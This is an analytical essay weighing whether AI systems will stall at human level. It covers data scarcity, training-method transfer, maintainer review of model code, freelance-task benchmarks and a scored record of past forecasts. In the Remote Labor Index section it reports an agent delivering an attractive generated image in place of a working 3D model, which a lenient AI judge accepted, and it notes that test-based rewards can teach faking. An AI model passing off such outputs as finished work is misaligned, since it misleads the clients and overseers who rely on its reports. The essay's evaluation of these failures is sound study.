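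Programmers do their work in text. A public code repository usually contains the program, its earlier versions, reports of faults and the changes that fixed them, and anyone can run the code to see whether it works. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has done a small piece of programming. A chief executive's memoir only describes the work, so a model that predicts its next line hasn't done any managing. Models might therefore stay below human level at managing or negotiating because the training text contains so few demonstrations of either, however skilled the demonstrators were.

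### Reed's argument about practice

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, uses this contrast in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) to dispute the common forecast that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will soon be better than people at everything.

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice. Reed thinks models have become good at whatever their developers gave them to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning tasks, which describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to fix a single fault in a leading model.
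2. Developers lack the data that most kinds of practice need. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, meaning that no public archive shows step by step how start-ups raise a second large round of investment. A method that learns ten times as much from each example still learns nothing if there are no examples.
3. Simulation can't fill the gap. A system that practises simulated negotiations needs a score, and without access to real negotiations it can't tell whether the score is right. Reed adds a more speculative point in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek: customers reveal what they want by making real choices in a market, so nobody can build those preferences into a simulator beforehand.
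4. The data will therefore come only from putting AI to work in the real economy, or from AI companies that rebuild parts of the economy themselves. Either would be slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Reed expects an isolated system to get better at its tests without getting better at the work. He leaves open the possibility that machines could surpass people, but says they would have to do the work first.

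Reed illustrates the second step with the card game Dominion. Claude can write persuasive advice about the game but isn't very good at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

The second step is also the weakest part of the argument, because most jobs leave some data. Companies keep emails, recordings of calls and successive drafts of contracts. AI developers mostly can't see these records, and Reed himself advises organisations that hold such data to use their bargaining power. Nobody has a record of what would have happened if the owner had made a different offer, but human negotiators have to learn without that too.

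### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

To show how misleading a score can be, Reed says human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that "AI auto-graders" accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The claim comes from a March study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by five models, the newest from late 2025. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score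 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Sometimes they objected to the code's style, but other changes broke something else or didn't fix the original fault.

Reed gets one detail wrong. The grader is a fixed set of tests, not an AI. This arguably makes the finding more serious, because developers use tests like these as verifiers when they train models to program. Even in programming, which has the best records and automatic checks, passing the checks often isn't enough.

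However, Reed says that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising acceptance rates, and the study doesn't show that. Acceptance rates also rose from the oldest model to the newest. They may have risen about ten points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review, and it doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

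Automatic tests can also reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct code. A model trained against such tests would sometimes lose reward for a good answer.

### Davidson's reply about learning methods

In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson agrees that trained networks transfer badly, so that a network trained on chess is no use at Go. But he argues that the methods used to train them transfer very well. The method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet people can use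 it to learn string theory.

Davidson therefore expects automated AI research to produce a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer, rather than expecting today's methods to learn every job from millions of recorded examples. Developers would refine the new method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real jobs, and keep whatever transferred. They would then collect real data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn to do most work within a year of the burst of progress that produced the method.

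The reply depends on AI research being able to produce a method that both transfers to new fields and learns from a few examples, and most of Davidson's examples don't show that it can. The methods behind AlphaGo Zero and transformers do transfer, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, and transformers usually need enormous amounts of data in each new field. Of his examples, only the human brain does both, which proves that it is possible but not that researchers will soon find out how. Davidson says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to.

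Reed doubts that researchers could recognise such a method inside a data centre because, unlike evolution, they would have no set of real problems varied enough for comparing methods. Davidson answers that digital tasks already vary a great deal, from accounting software to computer games, and that a method that transfers between those will probably transfer to a real job. This is plausible for work done mainly on a computer, but less convincing for negotiation, where the other side adapts and the result may not be clear for years.

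AI research also depends on skills that people rarely write down. Reed told Transformer that these include designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing clusters. Davidson agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because far more data exists on code than on good research judgement.

Davidson adds that the problem would return after each discovery. Models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that an AI had just invented would have no such literature, so models might be worse at using it than at using the transformer. Developers could have models write the missing material, and he expects this extra step to slow progress but not stop it.

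Current systems don't yet meet the condition. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

### Whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks

If practice at mathematics and programming made models better at everything, the missing records would matter less. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with a Qwen base model of 14 billion weights. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

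| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Difficult science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while training by imitation badly harmed several abilities. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form rather than from transfer, since the base model got only a tenth of the conversational questions right. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing reasoning models, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other fields.

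A later experiment found less consistent transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen base model and a 12-billion-weight Gemma model from Google on one set of 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but not at every other task.

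Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 attempts at each question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model had tried three strategies, and the trained model used the same one all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at that question, though it might have done so with more attempts.

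Their explanation is that the narrowing carries over to other tasks and helps only where the strategies that work in mathematics also work. If this is right, a model trained on mathematics might become better at calculating what a company is worth but no better, or even worse, at guessing how badly the buyer wants it.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar conflict. Training on mathematics usually helped with other mathematics tests but much less with programming, science and logic. The largest models, with 14 billion weights, got worse at logic puzzles as their training in mathematics went on.

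All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at transferring skills to new tasks. The tests also all have known answers, so even a large improvement wouldn't show that practice on checkable problems teaches a model to do work that nobody can grade.

### Agents on real jobs

Tests on commissioned work come closer to answering that question. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. An agent must complete the whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered.

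When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer agents also had better surrounding software, including a second agent that criticised the work before delivery, so not all of the increase came from the models.

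These projects fit Reed's argument fairly well, because the web has many finished buildings, rings and animations but few recordings of someone making them click by click. A success rate of 15.8% is low compared with the same models' results in mathematics, but it was rising quickly even without the wide deployment in every trade that Reed thinks is necessary. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from general ability and how much from developers buying or building practice tasks for this kind of work.

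Reed's point about scoring did well here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could open the files and inspect them, and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. When it judged two newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one job, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the difference. If a developer had used this judge's scores as a reward, training could have taught the language model to fake more pictures. The judge still ranked the language models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for telling which of two systems is better.

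The agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on jobs that had taken the professional longer. They still could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This fits the idea that the kind of practice a model has had matters more than the length of the task, although other explanations are possible.

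Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own work, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. That doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks, and a client or manager usually needs the whole job done. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

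Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and all of them can be done at a desk. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that this excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Tests of agents have hardly covered the work that Reed's argument is mainly about.

### Missing data or human data

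When work leaves little written record, models are limited by missing data rather than by human ability. If a thousand excellent negotiators had recorded their whole careers, a model could learn from those records, and the usual arguments about whether it could surpass the negotiators would apply. A model trained only on books about negotiation may negotiate worse than the people who wrote them, because those people left out most of what they knew.

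People face the same shortage. A new manager has usually read little about the company's particular problems, and what there is to read may be wrong. Managers learn by making decisions, watching what happens and asking colleagues. The important difference between people and current models is how well they learn from such experience, as Ilya Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. The second will probably have the better career, but he thinks models resemble the first.

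Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than language models do. He allows that evolution may have prepared people for skills such as seeing and moving, but they also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little practice, and those skills are too recent for evolution to explain. People can also judge their progress without a verifier, as learner drivers do when they sense that they took a corner badly. He thinks a superintelligent system might start work like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little, and learn each job by doing it. His view matches Reed's that the learning has to happen in the world, and Davidson's that the learning method matters most.

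Even someone who learns well from a few examples can learn only a little from the results of a few deals, because those results contain little information. Suppose one opening offer leads to a sale 50% of the time and another 55% of the time. Telling them apart by results alone would take about 800 negotiations with each, using a lead of two standard errors as the threshold. Someone who negotiates 20 deals a year for 30 years takes part in only 600. Good negotiators must therefore rely heavily on other evidence, such as the other side's questions and hesitations, and even they probably hold some mistaken beliefs for their whole careers.

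A system working for 1,000 such negotiators would see 20,000 deals in a year. Patel suggests that copies of one model could learn different jobs and combine what they had learned, which people can't do. If developers can make that work, a model might surpass the best negotiators because it has far more experience than any of them, even if it learns less from each deal. But companies would have to share their records, and many now buy AI services on the promise that the developer will never train on their data. Davidson expects some companies to sell access to their records and others to accept a model trained for their use alone. Such a model would protect a company's secrets but learn only from that company's deals.

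## The record of predictions that models would stop at human level

Nobody can settle the dispute between Reed and Davidson yet, because AI systems have done so little of the work the two disagree about. Older predictions about the limits of language models are easier to judge. Some have clear counterexamples, while others were too vague to test.

To score a prediction, we need to know which systems it covers, what they will fail to do, and by when. A claim that models will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed. The systems matter because developers have trained the leading models since 2024 with reinforcement learning as well as on text. If one of these models proves a new theorem, that refutes the claim that language models in general stop at human level, but not the claim that models trained only by pretraining do.

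### From GPT-3 to "doomed"

In the GPT-3 period, careful critics limited their claims to pretraining. In their 2021 TruthfulQA paper, Lin and colleagues recommended training models on objectives other than imitating web text, and post-training of that kind later made models repeat misconceptions less often. In casual discussion, people often made the broader claim that no future GPT could exceed human ability.

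Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models fail because they are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. An early mistake therefore affects everything after it. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his July 2023 talk at MIT, records the argument and his conclusion that nothing can make such models factual. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

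### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 500-token answer (about a page of text) is right only 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% of the time. Better training doesn't remove the problem, because halving e only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same accuracy.

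Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to correct. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

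Errors are not independent if they cluster on hard questions. Suppose a model never makes a fatal error on half of its questions and has a 2% chance of making one at every token on the other half. The average chance per token is still 1%, but the model gets about 50% of its 500-token answers right, instead of the 0.7% it would get if the chance were 1% on every question.

Errors also matter more at some tokens than at others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* separates k key tokens, on which the rest of the answer depends, from the remaining n − k:

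P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If 25 of the 500 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others have an error rate of 0.001%, the answer is right about 77% of the time. This weakens LeCun's argument but doesn't refute it, because accuracy still falls exponentially, though much more slowly, if longer answers have proportionally more key tokens.

Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model that is on track has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and one that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track. In a long answer, the chance of being on track at the end settles at

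r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 5%, this is about 83%, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 50,000. LeCun's formula is the special case where r is zero.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score of 77.9% on AIME suggests that r is well above zero for reasoning models. If a typical solution took 10,000 tokens, then under LeCun's formula that score would require no more than about one fatal error per 40,000 tokens. R1-Zero often stopped to reconsider its steps, so it more likely recovered from errors than made so few. With a proof checker, a model can also retry a rejected step before building on it.

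Reinforcement learning changed how these models learn, but they still write token by token, so LeCun's prediction covers them too. His claim that long answers almost always go wrong has therefore failed. His claim that models can't become factual is harder to judge, because they still make factual errors and he didn't say how many would confirm it.

LeCun deserves some credit for seeing that models would need to do more work when answering. The notes on his MIT talk describe a proposed system that, while in use, predicts the results of its actions and searches for good ones. Reasoning models also use much more computation on each answer. But he thought the field had to abandon generative models, and the mathematical results of 2026 came from language models.

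LeCun also makes an argument about what text leaves out. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives his estimate that a person would need 170,000 years to read a model's training text, while a four-year-old has already taken in more data through the eyes. At 20 megabytes a second for 16 hours a day, four years of seeing comes to about 1.7 × 10^15 bytes. A commenter who checked the figures found that the true rate might be a tenth as high, and the amount of useful information is probably far smaller still. The comparison may explain why models are weak at physical tasks, but it doesn't give a level at which their progress should stop.

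### Two academic versions

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates the errors that build up as a model writes, which it attributes mainly to the autoregressive design, from the worry that models trained to predict the next token may never learn to plan. Tests of planning could settle that worry only for models that had no other training. Later reasoning models had other training, so their success doesn't refute it.

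*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on reliability and analyzes how quickly a model's chance of an acceptable answer falls as the answer gets longer. The analysis of long answers assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for a printed biography, where a wrong date on the first page stays wrong. It is less reasonable for a reasoning model, which can abandon a bad approach and is judged only on its final answer. A program can likewise correct a value several lines after setting it wrongly. The analysis therefore can't show that reasoning models have such a limit on long answers.

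### Sutton's exception for mathematics

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview that Patel headlined with the phrase "dead end", Sutton says that language models are "about mimicking people" and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Taken literally, the claim that they can't predict what will happen is wrong. Language models had already beaten neuroscientists at recognising the real results of experiments, and a team of forecasting bots later tied with professional forecasters.

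Sutton seems to have meant something narrower. He said that a model isn't surprised when events differ from what it expected, and doesn't change as a result. Patel objected that a model solving a mathematics problem can notice a bad approach and start again. Both are right, since the model can change course within an answer while its weights stay fixed. Fixed weights are a separate limitation from any ceiling on ability.

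His actual prediction was that systems that learn from experience would perform much better than language models and eventually replace them, though he gave no deadline in that part of the conversation. A good test would give the same open-ended tasks to a system trained without human text and one that started from it. Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build the first kind of system, but there is nothing to compare yet.

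When Patel asked about models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered, "The math problems are different." He said that finding a proof is a matter of calculation, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves. He made this exception months before the major proofs of 2026, so it wasn't an attempt to explain them away. His June 2026 claim that generative AI can't make real discoveries is broader, and the proofs are evidence against it unless new theorems don't count as discoveries.

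The investor Martin Casado phrased the objection in June 2026 as "forever be a B+ player". This prediction can't be scored without specifying the subject and who the models are compared with. It was already wrong in mathematics, because OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. But B+ would overrate agents on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the best one matched the professional about one time in six.

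### A bet on the *Annals of Mathematics*

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a prediction that is much easier to check. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Litt would pay Besiroglu $750 if, by 2030, AI could produce number theory papers on its own that Litt judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals*. Otherwise Litt would win $250. Litt would break even on average if his chance of losing were 25%, so he presumably thought it was lower.

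Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published ten new mathematical results, because he expected the terms to be met very soon, though they hadn't strictly been met yet. Two months later, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a major result in number theory.

In 2025 Litt expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades, and he had never predicted a permanent ceiling. He attributes his mistake to having assumed that a model would need most of a mathematician's skills to write an *Annals* paper, and that a model able to write one such paper could write them all. Instead, models produced a narrow range of excellent work while still lacking many human skills. Litt thinks they made up for this with abilities that were already superhuman, such as how much mathematics they knew.

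### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

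Todd, a writer on AI and careers, included his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

He attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points each time gives 6%, 8% and 10%. Doubling gives 8%, 16% and 32%, which is closer to how low scores on these benchmarks tend to rise. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

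The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the progress in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

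These were mostly forecasts about speed. Someone who expects 97% in 2030 doesn't believe in a ceiling, and FrontierMath's problems already have known answers. Still, if models had been reaching a limit at human level, forecasts that extended the existing trend should have been too high, but on mathematics they were far too low. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The ceiling argument implies such a gap, but in 2026 models went from one to the other within months.

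Optimistic forecasts were less accurate outside mathematics and programming. Todd says the events described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, have arrived at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. His own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

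### Predictions that pretraining would be enough

Supporters of pretraining also made loose predictions. Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting text could make a model more capable than the people who wrote it, but he gave no deadline. The neuroscience test confirms this for one narrow task, but it doesn't show that a larger base model would have become superhuman at research or programming without further training.

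A commenter in one online discussion went further, calling it conceivable that a future GPT could produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis if prompted with an announcement of one. The eventual proof took a mathematician months of work with Claude and a proof checker. Nobody has shown that a base model could have produced it alone, but the largest base models have not been tested thoroughly enough to rule that out.

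By November 2025 Sutskever expected less from pretraining. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that its data is "very clearly finite", doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and describes a move from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning. These remarks count against the expectation that developers would reach superhuman ability simply by training larger models on more text, but they don't contradict what he said in 2023 about what prediction could do in principle.

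Todd's broader forecast of March 2025 has been more accurate. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents all to keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have.

### The scores

In this table, "refuted" describes only the outcome, because a forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance isn't necessarily mistaken when it happens.

| Prediction | Systems | Deadline | Test | Score |
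|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2021: other training will reduce misconceptions better than imitation | Base models | None | Truthfulness after post-training | Borne out |
| LeCun, 2023–24: long answers almost always go wrong | Autoregressive models | None | Accuracy on long problems | Refuted |
| LeCun, 2023–24: models can't become factual | Autoregressive models | None | No error rate given | Too vague |
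| Sutskever, 2023: predicting text can take a model past people | Base models | None | Base models against experts | Borne out on a narrow task, otherwise undecided |
| *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, 2024: models may not learn to plan | Models trained only to predict the next token | None | Planning tasks | Undecided |
| Survey of researchers, 2024: no major open problem solved until about 2054 | Any AI | 2054 (median) | A solution | Refuted |
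| Litt, 2025: no *Annals*-level number theory by AI alone | Any AI | 2030 | Litt's judgement | Conceded early |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | Any AI | End of 2026 | The benchmark | Refuted, far too low |
| Sutton, 2025: learners from experience will replace language models | Language models | None | The same tasks for both | Undecided |
| *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026: a ceiling on reliability | Autoregressive models | None | Whether later tokens undo errors | Undecided |
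| Casado, 2026: "forever be a B+ player" | Language models | None | No task given | Too vague |

Nearly all the predictions with deadlines were about how fast models would improve, and they underestimated the pace. Most predictions of permanent limits had no deadline, which made them harder to prove wrong and less informative.

### Whether critics changed their claims

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. He complains that some people now respond to each new result by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and then name something else that AI can't do yet.

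The dated statements fit this description only partly. Sutton had promoted reinforcement learning for decades before developers applied it to language models, so he didn't fall back on it after 2024. Lin and colleagues also recommended a change in training well in advance. LeCun's slides made no exception for reinforcement learning, and Casado spoke after it had become standard, so neither can now say that he meant only pretraining. Litt changed his mind and conceded a bet.

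People who quietly drop a claim are harder to find than people who made a bet, so this small group may make critics look more consistent than they were. Narrowing a claim can also be the right response to evidence. Someone who believed in 2022 that language models would never prove a new theorem, and now believes only that pretraining wouldn't have been enough, has learned something. But the new claim shouldn't get credit for being consistent with proofs that came before it.

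### Data as a limit on superintelligence

Google DeepMind's researchers still treat data as a possible obstacle, but at a higher level than the original objection did. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published on November 19, discusses how AI might go from human-level general ability to superintelligence. According to Koumpouras's Greek summary, *Google Deepmind* (2026), computing power for AI is growing tenfold each year, but the essay argues that progress also needs other advances, including new training data and the ability to form original concepts.

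Genewein and colleagues call this the "data wall" in their June report. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the report warns that models may reach it this decade and says it is uncertain whether model-generated data would fill the gap. This prediction is more useful than a general claim about imitation because researchers can test it by measuring whether models keep improving as the share of new human text in their training falls.
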